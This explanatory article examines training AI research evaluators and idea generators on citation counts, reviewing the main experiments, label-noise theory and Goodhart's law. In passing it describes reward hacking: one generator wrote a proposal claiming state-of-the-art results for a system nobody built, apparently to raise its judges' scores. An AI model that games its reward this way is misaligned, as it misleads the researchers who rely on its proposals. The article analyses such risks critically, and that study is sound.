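# Citations, hit papers and disruption scores as training targets for AI research judgment

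## What bibliometric outcomes are and how an AI model is trained on them

A bibliometric outcome is anything researchers can compute from the publication record after a paper appears, such as its citation count, its rank among similar papers or the standing of its journal. Universities, funders and governments use these measures to evaluate research. Several groups now also train AI models on them, hoping to teach research judgment, the ability to tell, before anyone does the work, which ideas are worth pursuing. Some call this research taste or scientific taste.

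Training on bibliometric outcomes addresses the lack of an automatic check for untested research ideas. A proof-checking program can accept or reject a proof, and a test suite can show whether a piece of software works, so developers can let a model attempt such tasks many times and reward the attempts that succeed. Someone who spends two years on a research idea learns only late whether it worked, and usually never learns what the rejected alternative would have produced. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training methods, makes the same distinction between mathematics and code, where a checker that returns only right or wrong works well, and open-ended tasks, to which it does not extend.

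Developers therefore look for existing data that can supply the answers, and the scientific literature is an obvious candidate. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats citation counts as the research community's judgment, formed over years of use. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) draws its examples from databases that cover about 120 million scholarly papers, more than any panel of paid experts could assess. But nobody compiled this data to answer the developers' question.

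### Citations and why authors make them

A citation is a reference in one document to another. A paper's citation count is the number of documents in a given database that cite it, so the count depends on the database. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (Waltman, 2015) includes a comparison in which the free search engine Google Scholar found many more citations for computer scientists than the subscription database Web of Science did.

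Scholars have long disagreed about why authors cite other work. The normative theory, which goes back to the sociologist Robert Merton, holds that they cite to acknowledge intellectual debts. The social-constructivist theory holds that they cite to persuade, because a reference to a respected work defends a claim against attack. In *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019) reviewed 41 studies and found that authors cite for very different reasons, some of them not scientific. One of those studies classified about 3,500 citations in computational linguistics by purpose. It found that 17.7% marked the use of the cited paper's methods, ideas or tools, 14.7% criticized the cited work, and about 47% were neutral mentions.

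Citing authors know best what influenced them, and in *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) surveyed 9,380 of them about 17,154 references in their own papers. The respondents rated 54% of the references as having had minor or very minor influence on their research choices, meaning at most something like an added sentence in the discussion. They had found roughly 42% of the references in the middle of the project or later, after making many of the choices that a reference could have shaped. The survey also gives some support for using citation counts, since highly cited papers seem to have more influence per citation as well as in total. A reference with a single citation had a 6.2% chance of having had major influence on the paper that cited it, compared with 15.6% for a reference with 1,000 citations.

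*A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015) reports less flattering motives for citing, from a survey of about 200 researchers. Some 46% said they would choose a paper because its author is popular, 32% thought it important to please a journal's editors by citing its papers, and nearly 10% would cite people who review for a journal in which they hope to publish. The sample is small and the shares are rough. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) describes how such motives feed back into citation counts. Authors who want rhetorical support pick papers with high rhetorical value, which depends partly on a paper's quality and partly on the citations and status it has already gained. A citation count gives every reference the same weight, whatever the motive.

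### Skew and delay

Citations are distributed very unevenly. *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions* (Bornmann and Leydesdorff, 2016) examined 1.4 million articles from 2010 and found that the most-cited 10% received nearly half of all citations. The share was 68.5% in the humanities and 40.6% in the agricultural sciences. Computer scientists, whose field supplies much of the training data for research judgment, publish heavily at conferences, where the skew is steeper. *The skewness of computer science* (2009) found that 56% of conference papers had no citations and 3% of them received more than half of the total.

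Most papers in a training set have similar, low citation counts, and a difference of two or three citations is weak evidence of merit. Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, adds that each paper's count depends partly on chance, so the same paper could end up with a different count if the whole process of reading and citing ran again. Developers therefore compare only papers with a large gap in citations, or sort papers into a few broad bands.

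They also have to wait for citations to accumulate. *The Journal Impact Factor* (2018) followed papers published in 1985 for 30 years. Physics papers received 16% of their 30-year total in the first two years, and psychology papers received only 7%. Biomedical research papers took eight years to reach half of their total, and social science papers took 14. Rankings can reverse in that time. The physics papers were ahead of the psychology papers for about five years and then fell behind.

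Early citation counts predict later ones better in some fields than in others. For mathematics papers from 1999, *Towards a new crown indicator* (2010) reports a correlation of just 0.25 between citations by the end of that year and citations by the end of 2008. Counting through the end of 2000 instead raised the correlation to 0.59. Short windows also undervalue papers whose recognition rises late and declines slowly, which *Qualifying threshold of take off stage for successfully disseminated creative ideas* (2019) gives as a reason to count over ten years. A developer therefore has to choose between recent papers, whose labels may still change, and old papers with settled labels, which may address questions the field no longer studies.

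Other bibliometric outcomes adjust or replace the raw citation count. A hit paper is one in the most-cited 1%, 5% or 10% of its field and year. A disruption index is a score from -1 to 1 that is high when later papers cite a work without citing the works it built on. Journal tier, the prestige class of the journal that accepted a paper, is known on the day of publication, but it describes the journal's papers as a group more than the individual paper. *The Journal Impact Factor* examined four biochemistry journals and found that fewer than 29% of papers received as many citations as their journal's official average.

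### From the record to a trained model

The simplest way to use such a record is to train a model from labels. The developer gives the model a paper's title and abstract, or a description of the idea with the results removed, and asks it to predict which of two papers gathered more citations or which band a paper belongs to. A training algorithm compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer more likely. Many thousands of rounds produce an evaluator, an AI model that scores or compares papers or research ideas. Developers then test the evaluator on papers kept out of training. For comparisons, the usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the evaluator's choice matches the label. Guessing gives 50%, or less if the evaluator must pick the same item again when the order of the two is swapped.

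An evaluator can also serve as a reward model, whose scores become the reward for training another model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which companies developed to make chatbots helpful. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a single score that reproduces their choices. Scores are usually linked to choices by the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(-d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training widens the gap between the scores of winners and losers in the data. When developers use bibliometric outcomes, the citation record replaces people's choices.

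Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. In training from labels, somebody must supply the right answer for each example. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for whatever the model produces, and so it suits an idea generator, an AI model that proposes research ideas. A common version is group-relative training, which runs in four steps:

1. The generator receives a prompt, such as a research goal, and writes several different ideas in response.
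2. The reward model scores each idea.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each idea's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. The result is the idea's advantage.
4. The algorithm changes the generator so that ideas with a positive advantage become more likely and ideas with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four ideas score 2, 3, 3 and 4. The average is 3 and the standard deviation about 0.7, so the advantages are roughly -1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes ideas like the last one more common and ideas like the first one rarer, and has no effect on ideas like the middle two. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) notes that the scores can come from a program that verifies answers, a language model that applies a written rubric, or a preference reward model. The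 arithmetic is the same in each case. Advantages depend only on how the scores compare within the group, so if all four ideas are weak, the least weak one still gets a positive advantage.

The generator is trained before its new ideas can gather citations, so its reward comes from a prediction of how other researchers would receive them. Any error in that prediction directly affects training. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which limits how much these errors can change the generator.

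### Four uses of a metric

The same metric can serve as a benchmark, a filter for human readers, a training label for an evaluator, or a reward for an idea generator. Each use demands more of the metric than the one before it.

*TastyBench*, an early benchmark, or fixed test, of research taste in language models, ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning by citation velocity, the rate at which they gathered citations over their first 15 months. It then asked models to compare summaries of the papers in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, since superseded, all predicted the order badly, and the team behind the test suspects that citations are a flawed proxy for something that nobody can measure directly. If that suspicion is right, people would misread a model's ability, but the direction of research would not change.

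People can use the metric, or a model's prediction of it, as a filter to choose what to read first. Waltman sometimes used citation counts this way to choose which publications to include in his own review. To be useful, a filter only has to improve on the order in which people would otherwise read. Readers can still overrule it once they open a paper, but they don't get to reassess the papers it hides.

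Random errors in training labels tend to cancel out over many thousands of examples, but systematic errors do not. If papers on fashionable topics get more citations than they deserve, training an evaluator to predict citations will teach it to favour those topics. Kale and colleagues worry that evaluators comparing papers with different research goals may respond to surface cues, such as a topic's popularity, instead of the merit of the idea.

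A correlation with merit that is strong enough for a benchmark may be far too weak for a reward. Benchmarks, filters and labels apply to work that already exists, whereas a reward changes which work a model proposes. Training moves an idea generator towards whatever the evaluator scores highly, including ideas unlike anything in the evaluator's training data. A flaw that affected few published papers can therefore become common in the model's output if it raises the score. Lambert calls the reward signal in such training at best a proxy objective and warns of overoptimization, in which training continues past the point where the true goal stops improving or gets worse.

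### What the metric is supposed to capture

Whether a metric meets these demands is a question of validity, meaning whether it captures what its users intend it to measure. Traag notes that research quality is unobservable, so nobody can compare citations with it directly. He defines an indicator as any variable that the thing of interest causally affects. If better work attracts more citations, then citations are an indicator of quality. If a famous university's name also attracts citations, regardless of the work's quality, they are a biased indicator. Acting on an indicator can also make it less valid, because people respond to its use and its earlier relation to quality may no longer hold.

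The quality of interest is unclear, because "worth pursuing" has several senses. An idea may be important, meaning that the answer would matter if someone found it. It may be sound, meaning that the proposed method could establish the answer. It may be feasible with the time, money and equipment at hand. Or it may be likely to win uptake, meaning that other researchers will read it and build on it. An idea can easily have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a careful study that overturns a medical treatment may be important and sound but gather few citations. A convenient software package may gather thousands of citations without answering any research question.

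Groups that train evaluators have chosen different definitions of success. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains models to predict which of two ideas will do better in experiments. This is close to predicting feasibility, and it doesn't address whether the result would matter to anyone. Tong and colleagues choose uptake, and define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it can be expected to receive over time. Citations are a valid measure of impact almost by definition in that case, but people can still dispute whether uptake is what they should want from research.

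Citation records are imperfect training data for judgment about ideas, even when the judgment is only about uptake. *TastyBench* separates strategic taste, such as the choice of a problem, from tactical taste, such as the design of an experiment. A citation count reflects both, along with the writing and the results, and there is no way to tell from the count which of them earned the citations. The record also consists of ideas that someone pursued and published, mostly because they worked. Abandoned projects leave few papers behind, so training on citations gives a model little of what experienced researchers know about when to stop a project.

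## The case for training on citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, by Tong, Li and colleagues, is the most developed attempt to train on citations. Tong and colleagues start by claiming that taste in science is more than personal preference. They borrow the philosopher David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. In their view, citation counts record such a verdict, because researchers reuse some papers and ignore others. Someone who builds on a paper's method has decided that it deserves months of work, whereas a reviewer gives an opinion after a few hours with the paper.

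Other sources of labels also have weaknesses. Paid annotators are expensive, and one annotator's preferences may differ from those of a research community. Kale and colleagues observe that most idea-generating systems aim for qualities a judge can assess immediately, such as novelty and clarity, and point to evidence that ideas that look good by those standards can disappoint in practice. Citations come later, but they reflect what other researchers did with the work.

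Citations are also free and plentiful. For *MIRAI* (2026), Li and Jacobson assembled the citation links among nearly three million papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. Their prediction model trained in about five minutes on a single graphics card. In March 2026, arXiv received a record 30,045 submissions, far more than experienced researchers can read, and most of these researchers know only a few fields well. An evaluator that captured even part of their judgment would help sort the submissions.

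These groups argue that citations are a strong enough signal of merit to learn from, and they offer experiments in support. None of them claims that citations measure merit perfectly.

### Learning to pick the more cited paper

Tong and colleagues took 2.1 million arXiv papers published through 2024 and paired those that shared a subfield and had similar publication dates. They kept a pair only if the two citation counts differed by at least 8 and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. Papers with 20 and 12 citations qualify, but papers with 100 and 75 do not. This left 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them from physics.

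The evaluator learned from these pairs by reinforcement learning. It read the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, wrote out its reasoning and named the paper it expected to have more citations. It made eight attempts at each pair, with a reward of 1 for a choice that matched the citation record and 0 otherwise. Suppose six of the eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about -1.73. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero, so the evaluator learns only from pairs it gets right some but not all of the time. The reward depends only on the final choice, and whatever reasoning tends to lead to the right choice becomes more common.

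For the main test, the team drew 1,000 pairs with wider gaps, in which the citation counts differed by at least 32 and by at least half of the higher count. A model had to pick the more cited paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score about 25% and always choosing the first paper would score zero. Training raised the score of the team's largest Qwen3 model, an open Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters, from 69.7% to 82.7%. It raised the score of a version with 4 billion parameters from 58.1% to 77.3%. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, scored 81.6% without any training for the task.

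A lead of 1.1 points over GPT-5.4 on 1,000 pairs could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science, by 87.5% to 83.5%. Citation training brought a fairly small open model up to the level of a leading general-purpose one, but not clearly beyond it. GPT-5.4 may also have had some help from memory, since the test papers appeared by 2024 and its training data could have included later writing about them.

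Tong and colleagues therefore ran tests further from the training data. The accuracies below are for the 30-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Before citation training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published in 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
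| Review scores at ICLR, a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Altmetric scores for online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The results on 2025 papers largely resolve the worry about memory. Accuracy still rose from 69.6% to 81.4% on 194 pairs from September to December 2025, all published after the base model's release. But the citation counts date from July 2026, when the 2025 papers were between about seven and nineteen months old, so the test shows that the evaluator can predict early uptake of new work, which is a weaker result than predicting long-term impact.

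Training on computer science alone improved accuracy in physics by 6.5 points, whereas training on all fields improved it by 16.8. Some of what the evaluator learns applies across fields, but more of it seems to be about what researchers in a particular field cite.

The ICLR result is the best evidence that the evaluator has learned something about merit, because reviewers are asked to judge a paper's quality, usually before it has many citations. But the comparison was easy, because the team used only submissions in the top and bottom 10% of average ratings, and the median gap between paired papers was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The Altmetric result is harder to interpret. Altmetric scores add up mentions in news stories, social media, policy documents and similar sources. An evaluator could predict them by recognizing good work, if good work attracts attention, or by recognizing fashionable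 topics. The gains persisted when the team matched papers by author and institution, or by topic.

### A tournament of ideas

Tong and colleagues then used their 4-billion-parameter evaluator as the reward model for an idea generator. The generator received the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and proposed a follow-up study, also as a title and abstract. Because a single idea is hard to score in isolation, the evaluator compared every pair of ideas generated from the same paper and predicted which would have more citations if both appeared at the same time. An idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

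A tournament of four ideas needs six comparisons. Suppose A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D.

| Idea | Wins | Reward (win rate) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | -0.45 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | -1.34 |

The average reward is 0.5 in every tournament, because each comparison produces exactly one win. Here the standard deviation is about 0.37, which gives the advantages in the last column.

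The method also works when the judgments don't form a consistent order. If D had beaten B in the example, B would still have beaten C and C would still have beaten D, so each of the three would have one win. All three would get a reward of 0.33 and an advantage of about -0.58, and A's advantage would rise to 1.73. In the actual training, each tournament had eight ideas and 28 comparisons.

To test the generator, the team gave it 200 papers and compared its ideas with those of the same model before training. Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on each pair of ideas. The 30-billion-parameter generator won 81.5% of these comparisons and 83.0% of those on another 200 papers published after the training period.

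As a control, the team also trained a second generator in the same way, but using the 4-billion-parameter model from before its citation training as the reward model. This generator beat the starting model in 73.0% of comparisons on the first set of papers and 70.5% on the later set. Since 50% would mean no improvement, a reward model without citation training was enough to produce 23 of the 31.5 points gained on the first set.

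The citation labels account for the remaining 8.5 points, and for 12.5 points on the later papers. With 200 papers in each test, these gaps are roughly two and three times their standard errors, so they are probably real. The rest of the improvement came from running tournaments with an ordinary language model as the referee. That referee also had to predict which idea would gather more citations, and it could draw on its general training to do so. The control therefore isolates the value of the 720,341 labels, but does not show how a generator would perform if citations were ignored altogether.

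The experiment shows that the generator learned to write proposals that language models predict other researchers will cite. The gap does not show that citation labels led to better research, because nobody carried out any of the generated ideas, which Tong and colleagues list as a limitation. The three judges, like the reward model, predicted which idea would gather more citations. Their majority vote was right for 84.4% of the published pairs in the team's benchmark, which is a fair reason to use them, but those pairs had wide citation gaps and known outcomes.

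### Sorting ideas into citation classes

Kale and colleagues included the research goal in the task so that a topic's popularity would not reveal the answer. A language model read about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 and extracted the goal and the proposed idea from each, leaving out the results. They then sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year, from at most 0.32 to 40 or more. They used half of the papers to train the evaluator and the other half for the generator, so that the generator could not benefit from examples the evaluator had memorized.

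The evaluator, built on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, predicted the right class for 48.0% of test papers, compared with about 20% for random guessing and 27.7% for GPT-5, which was not trained for the task. The evaluator was within one class of the right answer for 90.6% of papers. Rank correlation is a fairer comparison, because a model can order papers well and still misjudge the boundaries between classes. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, with 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. The trained evaluator scored 0.756 and GPT-5 scored 0.402.

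The team compared three versions of an idea generator. The first was the base model. The second had supervised training to reproduce the ideas in published papers. The third had the same training, followed by reinforcement learning with the evaluator's predicted class as the reward. Each version proposed an idea for each of 7,472 research goals taken from real papers. Three language models then judged whether each proposal was impactful relative to the original paper's idea. The impact rate is the share of proposals that passed.

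| Judge | Base model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% |
| Majority vote | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

Every judge ranked the reinforcement learning version first, often by a wide margin. The supervised version did worse than the base model in the majority vote, perhaps because it learned to imitate published ideas in every class, including those that hardly anyone cited, and did not learn to prefer the successful ones.

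The pass rates are much less certain than their order. GPT-4.1 passed four-fifths of the final generator's ideas, while GPT-5.1, the newest of the three judges, passed one-fifth, so the 51.66% pass rate depends heavily on the choice of judges. The study also has no control like the one in Tong and colleagues' work. Without a generator trained against a reward model that had never seen citation labels, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the labels.

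In the sample outputs, the generator's ideas became more specific, with named components and detailed training steps. Kale and colleagues regard this as progress towards ideas that people could implement. One example proposes a system for detecting fake faces shown to a face-recognition camera, and includes a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two standard datasets, although nobody had built the system. A judge that reads only the proposal may give credit for this nonexistent result, which the samples suggest may be one way the generator improved its scores.

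### Other citation predictors

Citation predictors that nobody has used as reward models also show how much information about citations a paper's text contains. *ForeCite* (Hull and Bihlo, 2025) trained language models to predict monthly citation rates from the full text of biomedical papers. The best model reached a rank correlation of 0.826 with the true rates after training on only 16% of a collection of more than 900,000 papers. Accuracy rose steadily with more data. For a small model trained on papers from before 2023, however, the correlation on newer papers fell from 0.713 to 0.511 by mid-2025.

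ForeCite rates papers from their full text, which includes the results, whereas research judgment has to work before there are any results. Hull and Bihlo themselves call citation rates a weak proxy for scholarly impact, and warn that authors could use such a tool to raise their scores by changing the wording without improving the science.

*MIRAI* predicts citation counts from only a paper's title, abstract and publication date. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with five-year counts for papers from 2021. For two-year counts of papers from early 2024, the correlation was 0.58, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

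Li and Jacobson also used *MIRAI* to filter new ideas. A language model wrote 32 proposals, each combining an influential older paper with a promising recent one, and *MIRAI* selected the proposal with the highest predicted impact. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, rated these selections better than unselected proposals in 48.3% of comparisons and worse in 36.0%, with the rest tied. But when Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model from Anthropic, chose both the recent papers and the final proposals, its selections won 62.0% of comparisons with *MIRAI*'s and lost 22.0%. Compared with no selection, *MIRAI* raised the judge's ratings for significance by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale but had no measurable effect on ratings for novelty or technical soundness.

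A citation-trained model gave better guidance than an ordinary language model in Tong and colleagues' experiment, but worse guidance in Li and Jacobson's. The judges' instructions may explain part of the difference. Tong and colleagues asked their judges which idea would gather more citations, whereas Li and Jacobson asked theirs to rate novelty, soundness, significance and clarity. If citation training mainly improves a model's knowledge of citations, it should help more when judges are asked about citations. The difference could also arise because *MIRAI* is a far simpler model than Claude Haiku 4.5, or because, as Li and Jacobson caution, two language models may share preferences that have little to do with real impact.

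### When errors in the labels average out

The best technical argument for citation labels is that, although they are often inaccurate measures of merit, a model can become more accurate than the labels it learned from if their errors are random.

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Who Said What* with a standard collection of handwritten digits. A small network trained on correct labels misread 1.01% of test images. When the team changed half of the training labels to a randomly chosen wrong digit, the error rose only to 2.29%, and with 80% of the labels wrong, only to 8.23%. When 80% of the labels on pictures of a seven are wrong, the errors are spread over nine other digits, so each wrong digit appears on about 9% of the pictures, while the correct label appears on 20%. A network that learns the most common label for each kind of picture will therefore read the digit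 correctly. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found accuracy above 90% on the same kind of task with labels only one percentage point better than chance. The method needs a large training set, because most of the labels cancel one another and leave only a small signal.

The same argument applies to citations. Suppose the better of two papers gets more citations 65% of the time, and the exceptions come from luck that can't be detected in the text. A rival paper may have appeared in the same week, or a prominent researcher may have happened to mention one paper in a talk. An evaluator can't learn to predict these events from an abstract. If the text reveals which paper is better, the best an evaluator can do with enough training pairs is to choose that paper every time. It would then be right about merit on every test pair but match the citation record on only 65% of them,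 so its measured accuracy would understate its judgment.

*MIRAI*'s results fit this account. It predicted five-year citation counts better than one-year counts, even though five years is further ahead. Li and Jacobson attribute this to the labels, since chance has more influence on a count that has had little time to grow.

Something similar can hold when a noisy evaluator supplies the reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed group-relative training with an imperfect checker that either approves or rejects each output. They found that the outcome depends on a single number:

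J = (share of good outputs the checker approves) - (share of bad outputs it approves)

A checker that approves 70% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones has a J of 0.3, the difference between the two rates. Their model predicts that training with any J above zero will eventually reach the same result as training with a perfect checker, only more slowly. It also predicts that training makes no progress when J is zero and that bad outputs take over when J is negative. Experiments in which a model learned to write Python programs showed the same reversal at zero.

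*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also predicts that a model trained on randomly corrupted rewards will improve on its starting point, but shows that it settles at a lower accuracy than it would with clean rewards, however long training continues. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the claim of robustness for realistic data, where the chance of an error depends on the question. In its experiments, corrections designed for errors that are equally likely on every question brought no significant improvement.

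That last condition matters most for citations, because many of their errors are not random. For example, a fashionable topic may bring a paper extra citations, and an evaluator can predict these from the abstract. An evaluator that learns to add a bonus for the topic will match more labels than one that doesn't. More training data makes this bias worse, because the evaluator can estimate the size of the bonus more exactly.

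In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) formalize this distinction. They study a student model that learns from the labels of an imperfect supervisor. The student inherits in full the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors in two imagined worlds have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the supervisors' largest errors are of a kind the student can reproduce. The theorems cover linear models, which are much simpler than a language model, so the numbers don't transfer to evaluators of research, though the distinction probably does.

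Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabeled data can show whether learning from a supervisor will help or harm the student. Some correct labels are needed, though sometimes only a few. For research judgment, those labels would be assessments of merit from a source other than citations. High accuracy at matching the citation record is not a substitute, because an evaluator achieves it by reproducing the record's visible biases as well as by recognizing merit.

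The strength of this argument for citation training therefore depends on how much of the error in citation counts can be predicted from the text. An abstract doesn't show an author's fame, so leaving out the names turns some of fame's effect into harmless noise. Some of the effect remains, because an abstract that describes an enormous training run suggests a rich laboratory, which may attract citations for reasons other than the quality of its ideas. A reward model with such a bias can still have a positive J overall. For example, it might approve 70% of good ideas and 40% of weak ideas overall, but 80% of weak ideas on one fashionable topic. A generator rewarded by this model would do best by writing weak ideas on that topic.

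### Why *TastyBench* found so little

The main result against training on citations is the poor rankings in *TastyBench*. Asking directly which project had gathered citations faster, rather than which one to pursue, made no difference. Replacing the short summaries with 300-to-400-word accounts of the methods did not help much either. Even with each paper's whole introduction and methods section, which often hint at the results, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of only 0.525 with the true one. The study had no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether an expert would have done better.

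The choice of papers is a likely reason for the contrast with Tong and colleagues. Lack of training cannot be the main one, because their untrained models also did well. Tong and colleagues tested their evaluator on pairs in which one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other. *TastyBench* started from papers published between January and March 2024 that already had at least 20 citations, and kept only those proposing new reinforcement learning algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning. The 38 remaining papers had all succeeded to some degree and were on nearly the same topic.

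An evaluator's accuracy can vary greatly with the choice of pairs, even if its skill stays the same. Suppose its scores have a correlation of 0.6 with citations on a logarithmic scale, close to *MIRAI*'s figure, and both follow a bell curve. It will pick the more cited paper in about 70% of random pairs. Its accuracy rises to about 87% when the gap between the two papers is 1.5 times the standard deviation of such gaps, and falls to 59% when the gap is only 0.3 times the standard deviation. So a score above 80% on widely separated pairs and a rank correlation of about 0.6 could reflect much the same ability.

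A narrow set of papers has a similar effect on correlations, which statisticians call restriction of range. If the correlation among all papers is r, and the selected papers have only a fraction u of the full spread in citations, the correlation among them falls to about

r × u / √(1 - r² + r² × u²)

With r at 0.6 and u at 0.4, the result is 0.29. In a sample of 38 papers, an evaluator with a true correlation of 0.29 could easily score anywhere from about zero to 0.55, so *TastyBench* cannot distinguish a moderately skilled evaluator from a useless one.

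Another difference is that *TastyBench* removed results from its summaries, whereas the abstracts Tong and colleagues used often report how well a method worked. Some of their evaluator's accuracy may come from reading that a method had already succeeded. This is unlikely to explain everything, because Kale and colleagues also removed results and their evaluator still ranked papers well across all of computer science.

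Both findings can therefore be correct. Language models can tell from a description which papers will get many citations and which will get very few, when the papers differ widely. There is much less evidence that they can rank good papers within one specialty. Even the pairs that Tong and colleagues matched closely by topic differed by at least 32 citations.

Someone deciding what to work on next usually has to choose among a handful of plausible ideas in one area. A reward model in a tournament has a similarly narrow choice, among eight ideas that one generator produced as follow-ups to the same paper. Tong and colleagues' reward model was right about 77% of widely separated pairs, but an evaluator with that accuracy may be far less reliable when it compares eight ideas of similar quality on one subject.

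## The case against making metrics the target

Opponents of citation training can accept that models learn to predict citations, but they object to making the metric a goal. The stronger position is that bibliometric outcomes should never serve as a reward, because a system rewarded for them will eventually raise them in ways that harm the research. Under the weaker position, these outcomes can inform people and serve as benchmarks, but should not steer research automatically. For example, a foundation could show its reviewers a model's citation forecasts, but nobody should train an idea generator to raise them.

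### What the reformers of research assessment object to

Much of this case is older than the AI systems it now concerns. Reformers first made it in several public declarations against using citation metrics to judge researchers.

A group of journal editors and publishers began the *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (DORA) at a meeting in December 2012. It mainly criticizes the use of the Journal Impact Factor, the average number of citations to a journal's recent papers, which was originally meant to help librarians choose journals. DORA tells institutions not to use journal-based metrics as a substitute for judging individual articles, or when deciding which scientists to hire, promote or fund. It also asks committees to judge scientific content rather than publication metrics. But it encourages publishers to provide metrics for individual articles, and researchers to cite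 them as evidence of impact. A developer who followed DORA would drop journal tier as a training label but could still show people a paper's citation count.

The Leiden Manifesto, by Hicks, Wouters and colleagues (2015), goes further. Its ten principles come largely from specialists in research metrics, including Waltman. The first is that numbers should support expert judgment and never replace it. In the ninth, the manifesto warns that a single indicator invites gaming and goal displacement, in which the measurement becomes the goal. In the 1990s, for example, Australia funded university research largely according to how many papers each university published. By 2000 a paper in a refereed journal was worth about 800 Australian dollars. Australian researchers published more papers, but in less-cited journals, which the manifesto takes as a sign that quality fell. The manifesto therefore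 uses a citation measure to detect damage from a publication target, which fits the weaker position better than the stronger one.

The Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment followed in July 2022. More than 800 organizations have agreed to its principles, according to CoARA, the coalition that promotes it. Signatories promise to base assessment primarily on qualitative evaluation, with peer review at the centre and responsible use of numbers in support, and to abandon inappropriate uses of journal- and publication-based metrics (COST, 2022). This leaves room for appropriate uses. CoARA's *The Commitments* calls peer review the most robust method known for assessing quality, but accepts that it has biases.

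All these texts are meant to protect researchers and the research system, and some of their reasons don't apply to model training. For example, the manifesto criticizes the h-index, a summary of a researcher's citation record, because it rises with age even if the researcher publishes nothing new. This objection doesn't apply to a generated idea, which has no age and no career to damage.

The Leiden Manifesto observes that the Spanish sociologists with many citations in Web of Science worked on abstract models or US data, whereas Spanish-language papers covered topics such as local labour law and family care for the elderly. An evaluator trained on that database would learn to favour the same kinds of work, and a generator trained against the evaluator would propose few studies of Spanish labour law. The manifesto also warns against false precision. A tournament among eight similar ideas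 risks this because it always ranks some above others, however small the differences.

In *Large language models and responsible research evaluation*, Thelwall (2026) applied the Leiden Manifesto's ten principles to quality scores produced by language models and found all of them still relevant. He notes that an evaluation system using citation rates alone rewards highly cited specialities, and so gives researchers a reason to move into them. Transparency is also harder with language models, because they are too complex for anyone to trace fully how they reach a score. According to the manifesto, no one should accept "a black-box evaluation machine", which comes close to describing a neural evaluator.

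### Four ways a proxy can fail

The manifesto's point about goal displacement is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value as a measure once it becomes a target. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

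Regressional Goodhart affects every imperfect metric. A paper's citation count reflects its quality and also luck, fashion and fame, so anyone who picks the most cited papers selects for all of these at once. The size of the effect is easy to calculate if quality and citations are jointly normal, meaning roughly that each follows a bell curve and that they are related in a straight line. Put both on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and let r be the correlation between them. Ideas with a citation score of c then have an average quality of

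r × c

and individual ideas vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 - r²).

| Citation score | Average quality if r = 0.3 | Share below average quality | Average quality if r = 0.5 | Share below average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 38% | 0.5 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 26% | 1.0 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 17% | 1.5 | 4% |

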